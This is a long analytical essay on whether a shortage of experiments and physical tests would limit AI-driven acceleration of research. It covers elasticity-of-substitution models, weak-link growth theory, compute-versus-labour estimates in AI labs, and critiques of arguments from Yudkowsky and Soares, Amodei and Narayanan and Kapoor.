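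*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, a 2026 review led by Andreas Bender, with Scannell and Shaywitz among the co-authors, calls the evidence of clinical benefit from AI "disappointingly limited". Shaywitz explains that the team compared equal improvements in speed, cost and success rates at each stage of development, and found that higher success rates around Phase II would help most. Much AI work instead goes into finding molecules that bind to a target, because there is plenty of data to learn from. Databases list more than a million such molecules, but companies have turned only a few thousand into drugs.

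Shaywitz also cites Daphne Koller, founder of the AI drug company insitro, who argues that researchers still understand too little human biology for AI to find cures in what they already know. In 2024, about a quarter of the industry's drug programmes concentrated on just 37 targets. Koller wants researchers to measure how human cells and tissues respond when disturbed, and to use AI to predict the effects of treatment from those measurements. That would require more physical experiments, though different ones from mass screening.

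By October 2026 the FDA had not approved any drug that AI had discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The candidate closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. In a Phase III trial, 36.5% of patients taking it had completely clear skin within 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% of those taking deucravacitinib, an existing pill (Campbell, *EADV 2026*, 2026). The FDA should decide whether to approve it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

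People disagree about whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug, because its discoverers combined machine learning with conventional simulation of molecules. Patient trials of deucravacitinib, which acts on the same protein, had already shown that the protein was a good target. Computers helped to design a better molecule for that target, which is the part of drug research where AI has had the most success.

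## Economic models of a scarce input to research

Drug companies gained access to vast numbers of cheap laboratory tests, yet new drugs became more expensive to develop. AI may create the opposite imbalance, with plenty of thought and too few tests. Economists have a standard formula for how output changes when one input grows and another does not. Their forecasts of how AI will affect research depend heavily on one number in that formula, and hardly anyone has tried to measure that number for research.

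### Tight and loose bottlenecks

The formula is

Y = [aL^ρ + (1-a)K^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Y is research output, L is the amount of thought that goes into it, and K is experimental capacity. K has to measure how much researchers can learn from tests in a given time. If it measured the number of tests, the drug companies' mass screening would count as a huge increase. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much thought matters compared with tests, and ρ (rho) sets how easily thought and tests can replace each other. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures that ease and equals 1/(1-ρ). The formula is called constant-elasticity because σ stays the same whatever the amounts of the two inputs.

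Suppose thought and tests have equal weight, and L, K and Y all start at 1. Now let L grow without limit while K stays fixed. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, the thought term drops out, and output approaches

(1-a)^(1/ρ) × K.

With a at 0.5 and ρ at -1, output can at most double. With ρ at -0.2, it can rise 32-fold.

| ρ | Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times the thought | With 100 times | With a million times | Ceiling |
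|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| -0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| -0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | None |

Tests limit output in every row except the last, but the limit is far tighter at -1 than at -0.2. Testing could therefore be the bottleneck, and AI could still make engineering ten times as productive. Even a loose limit slows the growth of output long before output reaches it. At -0.2, a hundred times as much thought gives only six times the output.

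When ρ is -1, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law, with a as the share of time spent thinking. Amdahl's law therefore assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and faster thinking reduces the time spent thinking but not the number of tests. If good thinking also makes some tests unnecessary, ρ is higher than -1.

Economists have mostly estimated the elasticity for making goods. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay about AI research, quotes Epoch AI's argument that thought and experiments probably limit each other in that field, because inputs often do elsewhere in the economy. Epoch AI's example is an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.7 would cap output at about five times its starting level. But research may be more flexible than manufacturing, because a researcher can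 invent a new kind of test, while a factory manager chooses among existing machines.

A comment under *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* criticises the formula itself, using the example of an AI company whose only computer is a man with an abacus. Because the formula caps the gain from either input, the staff could calculate that modern chips would make their research only about four times as fast. In reality, the computing available for AI experiments has varied about 100-million-fold over 13 years, while the labour has varied perhaps 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. The objection is a good reason not to extrapolate a value of ρ from modest changes to enormous ones, but it doesn't show that enormous amounts of extra thought would be as useful as the extra computing was.

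### Weak links

In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the same reasoning to a long list of tasks that machines take over one by one. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reports their result that if AI replaced people in generating ideas, growth could in principle accelerate without limit, but the parts of the economy that are hard to improve keep it bounded. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Automated tasks become so cheap that they make up a shrinking share of total cost, and nearly all the cost is then in tasks that have not improved.

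Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the unimproved tasks weak links. They ask how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of costs, output is multiplied by

(1/(1-s))^(σ/(1-σ)).

This is the ceiling from the constant-elasticity formula, written in terms of σ. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5. Work that people could do remotely at a computer might account for a third of the economy. If all of it became infinitely productive, output would rise by just under a fifth at Jones and Tonetti's preferred σ of 0.3 and by 50% at 0.5, and would more than triple at 0.75.

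Charles Jones notes that computers can invert a matrix at enormous speed, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth will not speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that limit overall output.

Jones and Tonetti based their forecasts on American economic data since 1950. They estimate that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. By their estimates, productivity grew mainly because more tasks were automated after 1950, without which 87% of the growth up to 2023 would not have happened. No statistical office records when each task was automated, so they got this information from ChatGPT's research tool, and they call the measurement "heroic".

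In their simulations, growth depends heavily on the speed of automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business as a whole, income per person in 2060 will be only 13% higher than with steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth will approach 10% a year by 2040, and income will become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. No economy's income can actually become infinite, but economists use such results to identify explosive growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. These figures come from a draft of March 2026. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), growth in the paper's fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040, so the figures seem to have changed within a few months. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, because he thinks automation will come sooner.

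This model does not fit physical tests well. Its weak links are tasks that people perform, and it assumes that machines improve quickly. Furnaces and wind tunnels would count as machines, but they have improved far more slowly than computers. The arithmetic of weak links also applies to testing, but Jones and Tonetti's estimates of how fast the links disappear may not.

Other economists use a formula that sets no upper limit on research productivity when one stage fails to improve. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) divide research into four stages (generating questions, generating ideas, designing and testing) and multiply the productivity of each stage together. A field with very unproductive testing therefore produces almost nothing. But if designing becomes 100 times as productive and testing stays the same, total productivity also rises 100-fold. Multiplying the stages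 amounts to assuming an elasticity of substitution of one between them. Agrawal and colleagues expect experiments and clinical trials to hold back progress, but they base this on their judgement about those stages, not on the formula.

### How fast automation has to spread

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) applies a task model to research. He finds that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The share can matter much more than the productivity. In the 100-week project used to illustrate Amdahl's law, speeding up 40% of the work 100-fold made the whole project about 1.7 times as fast, and speeding up that work further hardly helped. If AI could do 60% of the work at that speed, the project would go almost 2.5 times as fast.

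Even tight bottlenecks allow rapid growth if automation keeps spreading. Suppose machines are already so productive that only the tasks people still do limit output, and the share of those tasks halves every year. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, output would double each year if σ is 0.5 and rise by about 35% a year if σ is 0.3. If automation stops when people still do 5% of tasks, the total gain is limited to 20-fold if σ is 0.5 and about 3.6-fold if σ is 0.3.

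In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy where better technology in one sector speeds up research in others, and higher output pays for more research. When they simulate fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. In the model, bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

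Jones and Tonetti disagree with Davidson and colleagues less than their headline results suggest, and largely about how quickly machines will take over the weak links. Both models produce explosive growth if this happens quickly enough. Some physical tests take a fixed time whether a person or a machine runs them, so automating them wouldn't remove them as weak links.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI replacing human thought, but leaves the question of whether experiments could stop the process to later research. In its model, each 1% advance in AI technology shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by a fixed percentage. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing a wider range of models, find that fully automating production would greatly raise growth by itself, while automating research alone might not.

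Present-day AI doesn't seem to have started such a process. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate that each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has been making AI research about 9% more productive. AI progress would start to accelerate without more staff or computing once that figure reached about 15%. The figure has been rising lately, but a shortage of computing for experiments could lower it again.

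### Work that people cannot divide

Most growth models raise total research effort to a power λ (lambda), which is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work. With λ at 0.5, four times the effort doubles the pace of progress. But with enough researchers, progress in these models can still reach any speed.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an Epoch AI report, argues that adding researchers can't speed up progress without limit. He imagines a factory whose managers want to produce robots faster. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably in several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would help by letting the engineers test many changes at the same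 time.

Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology, which includes anything that helps people divide research, work on the pieces simultaneously and combine the results. In his model, the pace of research depends on whichever is scarcer, the research effort or the technology for using it all at once. He describes three possible outcomes once AI has automated research.

| How fast parallelization technology improves | Result |
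|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | Explosive growth, as in the usual models |
| More slowly than effort, but faster than technology in general | Explosive growth, but later |
| Only fast enough to support steady growth | Growth may be faster, but it does not keep accelerating |

AI researchers might be easier to organise than human ones. Each new copy of a model starts with everything the other copies have learned, and the copies can share code and experimental records. But they also share the model's biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He therefore expects a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together, followed by further limits.

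His argument is theoretical, and he thinks a shortage of research effort has usually been the more important limit in the past. He proposes measuring the other limit by giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording when extra agents stop helping.

The robot factory also shows that the constant-elasticity formula, which has no term for test latency, leaves out the time engineers spend waiting for one result before they can plan the next test.

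### What falling research productivity shows

In 2020 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb published the best-known evidence that research is becoming less productive. They divided the growth rate by the amount of research behind it for computer chips, crops, medical treatments and the American economy as a whole. In nearly every case, research effort had risen steeply while growth had stayed steady or slowed. Research productivity in the whole economy had halved about every 13 years. They also estimated that Moore's law now takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

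Bloom and his co-authors mostly measured the number of "researchers" by dividing research spending by the pay of a highly skilled worker, rather than by counting people. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that this spending includes equipment as well as labour.

Suppose a chip company pays ten researchers $200,000 a year each, and years later has to spend $36 million a year to make progress at the same rate. It may have hired another 170 researchers, or kept the original ten and spent the other $34 million on furnaces, microscopes and trial chips. Dividing spending by the $200,000 salary gives 180 researchers in both cases, so measured research productivity falls 18-fold. This measure doesn't distinguish between a shortage of thought, which may explain the hiring, and a shortage of tests, which may explain the equipment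 purchases.

Several explanations fit the decline. *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* describes the "burden of knowledge", the growing amount researchers must learn before they can contribute. People now publish their first solo papers and make their great inventions later in life. In this account, thought has become more expensive. Larger clinical trials would cause the same decline by making tests more expensive. Researchers duplicating each other's work would also cause it.

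Telling these explanations apart requires separate figures for thinking and testing, preferably from a period when one became much cheaper than the other. Economists have tried to do this for AI research.

### Two estimates from AI research

An AI researcher typically runs an experiment by training a model with some change and measuring its performance. This takes computing time and hardly any hands-on labour. Computing has also become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so AI companies' response to this change should show how easily they can substitute computing for researchers.

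Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and computing for the research it wanted to do. In that case

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant,

where K is research computing, H is the number of staff, w is their pay and r is the price of computing. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to pay, the company uses σ% more of it per employee.

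Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58. A company with an elasticity that high could replace computing with thought fairly easily, and a fixed stock of computers would not put an upper limit on its research.

They then assumed that a company needs experiments close in size to its largest models, because smaller ones do not show what will work at full size. Each useful experiment then needs more computing as the largest models grow. This lowered the estimated elasticity to -0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thought achieves nothing without extra experiments.

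The same purchases can support opposite conclusions. Suppose computing becomes 10 times cheaper, while a company's largest models grow to need 1,000 times as much of it. If the company also buys 1,000 times as much computing for research, it seems to have switched eagerly to a cheaper input. But a full-size experiment now costs 100 times as much, and the company still runs the same number of them, which suggests that it is paying far more for something it cannot replace.

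Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data.

| Data | σ, counting all research computing | σ, counting near-full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | -0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | -0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | -0.01 |
| Computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | -0.13 |

The gap between the columns holds in every check. But even under the more optimistic assumption, the estimate is 0.89, which is below one, and its margin of error includes one. It therefore doesn't reliably show that thought can replace computing without limit.

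Some statistical evidence supports the full-size assumption. If the size of experiments did not matter, adding the size of the companies' models to the calculation should have made little difference, but it made a large one. However, the data for this version are much worse. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the estimate badly wrong.

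Even the ratio for OpenAI is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10%, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research. Using the wrong ratio would not bias the estimate unless the true ratio changed over the years.

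Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the pair's earlier findings inconclusive. They propose that AI companies randomly vary how much labour and computing each research team gets, then compare the teams' progress. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

### Whether small experiments predict large ones

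Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, also call the evidence on computing mixed. They accept that AI could not set off runaway progress through software alone if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, but they think nobody knows whether they do. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, likewise treats whether improvements carry over from small models to large ones as a key question in the debate.

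Predictive validity is a problem here too, because results from small models may not hold for large ones. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large models much more than models trained with little computing, so a researcher who tested it only on a tiny model could have underrated it. But researchers can already predict some properties of large models by training a series of very small ones and extending the trend. Better thinking might improve such predictions, which would let researchers run many more useful experiments on the same computers.

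Time may be a separate limit. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more, and that there is no direct evidence of how much this would slow a company with unlimited AI researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* predicts that a fixed supply of computing power and long training runs will both slow progress, but describes plausible ways round them, such as continuing to improve a model that has already been trained.

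### From computing to furnaces

AI companies can shift computing power from thinking to experiments unusually quickly, because the same chips can do either. A company could stop running AI researchers on some of its computers and start training test models there the same afternoon. An aircraft maker can't convert spare computers into a wind tunnel, and a new tunnel takes years to build. Engineers who depend on physical tests may therefore be less able to make this shift, at least in the short run.

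Whitfill and Wu's method would also be harder to apply to physical tests, because it requires a large change in price that does not come from a change in the work itself. Clinical trials, for example, have become more expensive partly because regulators have asked for more evidence. The price of a trial and the amount of testing each drug needs rose together, so it would be hard to tell how companies responded to the price alone. The estimates for AI research also provide no evidence about hands-on labour, because AI experiments use so little of it.

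One of these differences favours physical engineering in some fields, where engineers have better theory than AI researchers do. Boeing's engineers could use the equations of airflow to replace most of their wing tests, while AI researchers have no comparable equations for predicting whether a new training method will work. Thought may therefore replace tests more easily in wing design than in AI research. The reverse may be true of fields like biotechnology in the early 1990s, where engineers could not trust a laboratory result to hold in the factory.

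The elasticity can also change within a field. For example, once chemists had a good laboratory test for hepatitis C drugs, thinking about which compounds might work became far more valuable. A formula with a constant elasticity describes research with existing tests, and none of these models predicts how often researchers will invent better ones.

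## Arguments that greater intelligence needs fewer experiments

Economic models show how a shortage of tests can hold back research, but not how much a far more capable thinker could do about it. Nobody has yet seen such a thinker develop a physical technology, so writers on AI argue from history and general principles.

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the most confident case that greater intelligence needs fewer experiments. They think that waiting for test results would slow a superhuman AI much less than most people expect.

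### Six ways to save tests

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a civilisation of outstanding scientists and engineers who think 10,000 times faster than people. A one-month test would feel to them like more than 800 years, so they would have a strong reason to look for ways to avoid it. The supplement suggests six, and engineers and scientists have already used versions of all of them.

| Way to save tests | Precedent | When it fails |
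|---|---|---|
| Find the answer in old data | The better air-pressure figures that others had published before the Wrights needed them | Nobody has measured what matters |
| Find a faster test that is as reliable | BASF's 2-gram catalyst samples | The fast test ranks candidates wrongly |
| Run many weak tests at once | Several quick laboratory tests of one drug | The tests share an error |
| Combine tests and untangle the results | Experiments that vary several things together | Too many things affect one another |
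| Build faster apparatus | DNA sequencing machines | Developing the apparatus takes slow experiments |
| Build something that works whichever guess is right | A clock correction that engineers could switch on in orbit | The guesses are too many or need conflicting designs |

Combining samples can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose one of 1,000 samples is contaminated. Instead of testing them one by one, a technician could give each sample a ten-digit binary number and mix ten pools, one for each digit position. Each pool contains a little of every sample that has a 1 in that position. The ten pools can be tested at the same time, and those that test positive show which digits of the contaminated sample's number are 1s. The technician has cut the number of tests a hundredfold by thought alone, but each test takes just as long, and if two samples are contaminated, the results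 may point to a third.

No thinker could be sure of finding one sample among 1,000 with fewer than ten yes-or-no tests, because each test can at best halve the possibilities. A better thinker can need fewer tests by ruling out possibilities beforehand. In principle, 12 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one of BASF's 2,500 catalyst formulas, but Mittasch's team could not pool its samples, because mixing catalysts changes how they work.

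Running many weak tests has a different limit. Suppose each test's scores have a correlation of r with real quality, and the tests' errors are unrelated. The average score from n tests then has a correlation of

r / √(r² + (1-r²)/n).

If r is 0.4, ten tests together reach 0.81 and a hundred reach 0.97. But if the tests share half of the variance in their errors, ten reach only 0.51, and adding more can never raise that above 0.53. Laboratory tests on cells probably share such errors, because none of the cells is inside a human body. To get past the limit, researchers would need a different kind of test, and Yudkowsky and Soares have to assume that a superhuman AI could usually find one.

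The proposed examples of faster apparatus are conjecture. One is a bacterium that would carry the genes for every drug a researcher wants to try, so that a laboratory would have to make only one organism. Another is a bacterium that would take instructions from an AI by radio. Developing either would require biological experiments, which could go only as fast as present-day bacteria grow.

### Einstein and the eclipse

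Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. During an eclipse in May 1919, teams organised by Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington photographed stars near the Sun and found that the Sun's gravity bent their light about as much as Einstein had predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that physicists didn't need to wait for this result, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. In their view, scientists insist on new observations mainly because people fool themselves and sometimes cheat, and a careful reasoner could do without this requirement.

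Mercury's orbit was strong evidence for Einstein's theory of general relativity. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves round by 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory allows, and Einstein's equations gave that figure without any adjustment. Einstein needed no new measurement because astronomers had already spent more than 150 years observing Mercury. The discrepancy is only about an eighty-fourth of a degree per century, and Urbain Le Verrier found it in 1859 using records of Mercury crossing the face of the Sun between 1697 and 1848.

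Einstein completed general relativity in November 1915, three and a half years before the 1919 eclipse that tested it, not eight years as the supplement says. The eight years run from 1911, when he first calculated how far the Sun should bend starlight and got half the correct value. German astronomers went to Crimea to check that value during the eclipse of August 1914, but war broke out and the Russians interned them. If they had succeeded, their photographs would have contradicted his prediction. Einstein corrected the figure in 1915 by reasoning, before anyone had measured it. This supports the claim that thought can replace a test, but it also shows that even Einstein could be wrong for four years without one.

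Yudkowsky and Soares add that a more capable civilisation could have found faster tests, such as looking for the effects of black holes or putting clocks on satellites. A clock in orbit would produce a result within a day. But in 1915 nobody had a rocket that could reach orbit or a clock accurate enough for the test, and developing them took decades of physical work.

Satellite clocks also show how engineers can design a device to work whichever answer turns out to be right. According to the supplement, navigation satellites carried two clocks, one corrected for Einstein's theory and one not. The first caesium clock in orbit, launched on an American satellite in 1977, had a correction that controllers could switch on from the ground. They switched the correction on after about 20 days, having found that without it the clock gained about 38 millionths of a second a day, within 1% of the theory's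 prediction.

Covering both answers was easy because there were only two and a switch could choose between them. Ten separate yes-or-no uncertainties would make 1,024 combinations. Some choices also exclude each other. For example, the F-1's engineers could not have built one injector with all 14 injection patterns they tried.

General relativity is probably an unusually favourable example. The theory has almost no adjustable parameters, and the Solar System is simple and well measured. Even so, in 1961 Carl Brans and Robert Dicke proposed a rival theory that also fitted the existing data. Physicists needed much more precise measurements, some from radio signals sent by space probes, to rule out all but the versions that nearly match general relativity. The behaviour of a rocket engine or a living cell could depend on far more details.

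### The Human Genome Project

Yudkowsky and Soares use the Human Genome Project, an effort begun in 1990 to read the three billion letters of human DNA, as an example of people noticing bottlenecks and removing them. The organisers expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the supplement that most of the work took place in the last two years "using improved methods and equipment".

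New sequencing machines drove DNA through hair-thin tubes, replacing slabs of gel that technicians had to prepare by hand. Programmers also found ways to assemble millions of overlapping fragments by computer, which saved some of the laboratory work of mapping each fragment's position.

The project is only modest evidence, however, that intelligence has a large effect. It took 13 years instead of 15, which is about 1.15 times as fast as planned, and the planners had already counted on sequencing becoming much cheaper. The project is better evidence that people can make tests faster by redesigning the apparatus.

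The human genome sequence announced in 2003 left out about 8% of the genome, mostly long stretches in which the same letters repeat. The sequencing machines read DNA in pieces so short that many different arrangements of the repeats would have produced the same pieces, so more thought about the same data could not have filled the gaps. Researchers published the missing parts only in 2022, after they had machines that could read much longer pieces.

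### Spacecraft that have to work first time

Yudkowsky and Soares contrast carefully planned space probes with constantly tested software. They also note that designers equip probes with general-purpose instruments, so that someone who thinks of a new experiment can run it by remote control instead of launching another probe.

NASA's Curiosity rover landed on Mars in 2012, lowered on cables from a rocket-powered platform. The landing worked at the first attempt, although engineers could never rehearse all of it on Earth, where gravity is stronger and the air much thicker. They had simulated it many times, tested the parachute in a very large wind tunnel and flown the landing radar on a helicopter and a jet. The mission cost about $2.5 billion. NASA missed its 2009 launch date and had to wait two years for Earth and Mars to line up again.

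The Curiosity rover is good evidence that analysis and tests of the parts can replace a test of the whole, at least where engineers know the physics well. Much of the project's money paid for skilled people's time, so many more projects might work this way if AI made that work cheaper. This may be the most plausible way AI could reduce full-scale testing.

Curiosity's landing is weaker evidence that engineers could have skipped the tests of the parts. NASA tested a larger parachute for future Mars landings in high-altitude flights in 2014 and 2015, and it tore both times. The engineers had much the same tools and experience as Curiosity's, but they could not reliably calculate how a huge sheet of fabric would behave as it opened at supersonic speed.

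### Amodei's estimate for biology

Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of an AI that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than people. He asks how much a little more intelligence adds when everything else stays the same, which economists would call its marginal return.

He names five things that reduce the returns: events in the outside world take time, data may be missing, some systems are chaotic, laws and ethics forbid some actions, and physical laws make others impossible. Over longer periods, he expects intelligence to overcome many of these limits, though not the physical laws.

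He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, often a tool for measuring cells or altering them precisely, drives more than half of the progress in biology. He expects biology to advance about ten times as fast because he thinks more talented researchers would make such discoveries at least ten times as often. As evidence, he notes that a few people make many of these discoveries, that successful projects often had little money, and that some discoveries could have come years earlier.

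His example of a late discovery is the gene-editing method CRISPR, which uses part of the immune system of bacteria. He says biologists had known about this system for some 25 years before anyone used it to edit genes. But in 1987 they had seen only an unexplained repeated pattern in bacterial DNA. In 2005 several groups recognised pieces of viruses between the repeats, which they could do because other researchers had sequenced those viruses. Experiments over the next seven years confirmed the immune function and showed how the cutting mechanism worked. Missing data and slow experiments therefore account for much of the delay. Some of the delay was avoidable, since Francisco Mojica, one of the discoverers, spent more than a year getting the 2005 result published.

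Amodei is very sceptical that AI could achieve a century of progress in one year, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time, but he is open to the idea of a thousand years' worth in five to ten. These views are consistent because separate projects can run in parallel. A cure that needs five discoveries in sequence, each with a year of experiments, would take at least five years, but with enough laboratories AI could pursue a thousand such cures in that time.

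He also expects clinical trials to get faster, since he thinks they are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The statistics support part of this, because the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect. A drug with four times the effect needs about a sixteenth as many patients.

Amodei's example is the COVID-19 vaccines. By his count, regulators approved them in nine months, and he thinks they could have done so in about two. Drawing on years of earlier research, Moderna finalised the genetic sequence of its vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. The US regulator authorised the vaccine in December, so design took almost none of the time. The vaccine worked extremely well, but its main trial still needed about 30,000 volunteers, because fewer than 200 of them caught the disease while the company collected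 its results. A powerful treatment for people who are already ill could be tested in a far smaller trial.

Amodei calls the factor of ten a guess, and his company sells AI. Others think he is too cautious. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong forum discussion of his essay, one reader doubts that anyone can be confident that most of these bottlenecks are unavoidable. Duraisamy warns that his own use of Amdahl's law assumes fixed proportions, which might change once intelligence crosses some threshold. Both objections are reasonable, but neither writer offers a number to replace Amodei's.

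### Chaos and missing data

In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow until the forecast is useless. If the error doubles every two days, measurements that are a thousand times more accurate extend the useful forecast by only about 20 days, because 1,000 is about ten doublings. Once a forecaster is making full use of the measurements, better thinking cannot extend the forecast any further. Amodei gives the example of three bodies moving under one another's gravity. He argues that even a very powerful AI could generally predict their paths only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.

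Chaos probably limits engineering less than it limits forecasting. An aircraft designer needs to know the average drag, not where each eddy will go. Engineers can also choose designs that damp disturbances, as the baffles did in the F-1 rocket engine.

Missing data are a more common problem for engineers. Like Kevin Kelly, Amodei doubts that far more intelligent physicists would get much further without new collider results, though he thinks they might build a bigger collider sooner. If two theories predict the same results for everything measured so far, physicists cannot tell which is true by reasoning alone, though they may think of a cheap measurement for which the predictions differ.

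### Learning from use

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, partly because of limits on experiments. They argue that AI will probably have to experiment on people or organisations to go beyond what people already know, in anything from drug testing to economic policy. They think societies probably won't let such experiments multiply quickly, and shouldn't (main passage quoted in *Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts' analysis of the essay).

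This argument is strong for medicine and public policy, where trials can hurt people, but weak for turbine blades and catalysts, which a company can test to destruction without anyone's permission.

They also argue that developers learn most from failures in real use. Second Thoughts contrasts AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which came from about 20 years of work and had to be proven on the road at each stage. Another of their examples is a program for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan concludes in the slides *AI Normal Technology* that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing.

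These cases are good evidence that earlier systems needed practice in the real world, but it is conjecture that far more capable ones will need as much. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, asks Narayanan whether an AI might learn general skills from games, code and simulations, where data are easy to collect, and then apply them elsewhere. Narayanan agrees that such learning would count against his view, as would truly convincing simulations.

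Yudkowsky and Soares claim that AI can already learn to control robots, sometimes in simulation alone. In 2023 a racing drone from the University of Zurich beat three champion human pilots after training in simulation. Its builders used recordings of real flights to correct the simulator, but this took far less physical data than training the drone by trial and error in real flights. Flying a drone round a known course is still a much narrower problem than driving in a city.

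Narayanan also distinguishes tasks by how much harm a mistake would do. He finds AI research tools more useful than AI shopping agents, partly because a flawed report does less harm than a wrong purchase. By the same reasoning, engineers should let AI do calculations before they let it control a chemical plant.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people already perform nearly as well as possible at some tasks, such as forecasting elections, because chance decides so much. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they explain that better polls can raise this limit. Here they are close to Amodei, because in their account missing data limits the forecaster.

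The guide's broader claim is that AI cannot remove obstacles outside itself by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century despite the enormous costs of not modernising. This is good evidence that adoption can be slow, but weaker evidence about invention, because a company can develop and test a new engine years before airlines buy it. Slow adoption can still slow invention, because some faults appear only in use, and engineers cannot learn about those until they have customers.

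### AI that directs human workers

Even if thought could replace most tests, somebody would still have to build the apparatus and the product. *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that a shortage of labour would be temporary. They call the note rough and are less confident in it than in their usual work. They also accept that some technologies may not advance faster until there is more physical equipment for experiments.

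At first, people would do the physical work and AI would direct them. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so an AI could watch them and give each specific advice. The AI would also reorganise factories and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain in physical output as follows.

| Source of the gain | Estimated increase |
|---|---|
| Workers become about as productive as the best | 2 times |
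| Firms become about as well run as the best | 3 times |
| Office workers move to manual jobs | 2 times |
| All three together | About 10 times |

Studies have measured the differences between workers and between firms. In two studies that the note cites, a worker three standard deviations above the mean would produce 1.6 to 1.9 times the average. Firms two standard deviations above the mean are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as average. The claim that AI could raise everybody to that level is conjecture. The best firms also have better equipment, as the note acknowledges, and probably better workers, so multiplying the factors may count some of the gain twice.

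The estimate for the increase in manual workers is the weakest. A LessWrong commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, so moving office workers into manual jobs could hardly double the manual workforce. Another critic, David Manheim, thinks the note underestimates the gain from better work, because a few workers may be many times better than average.

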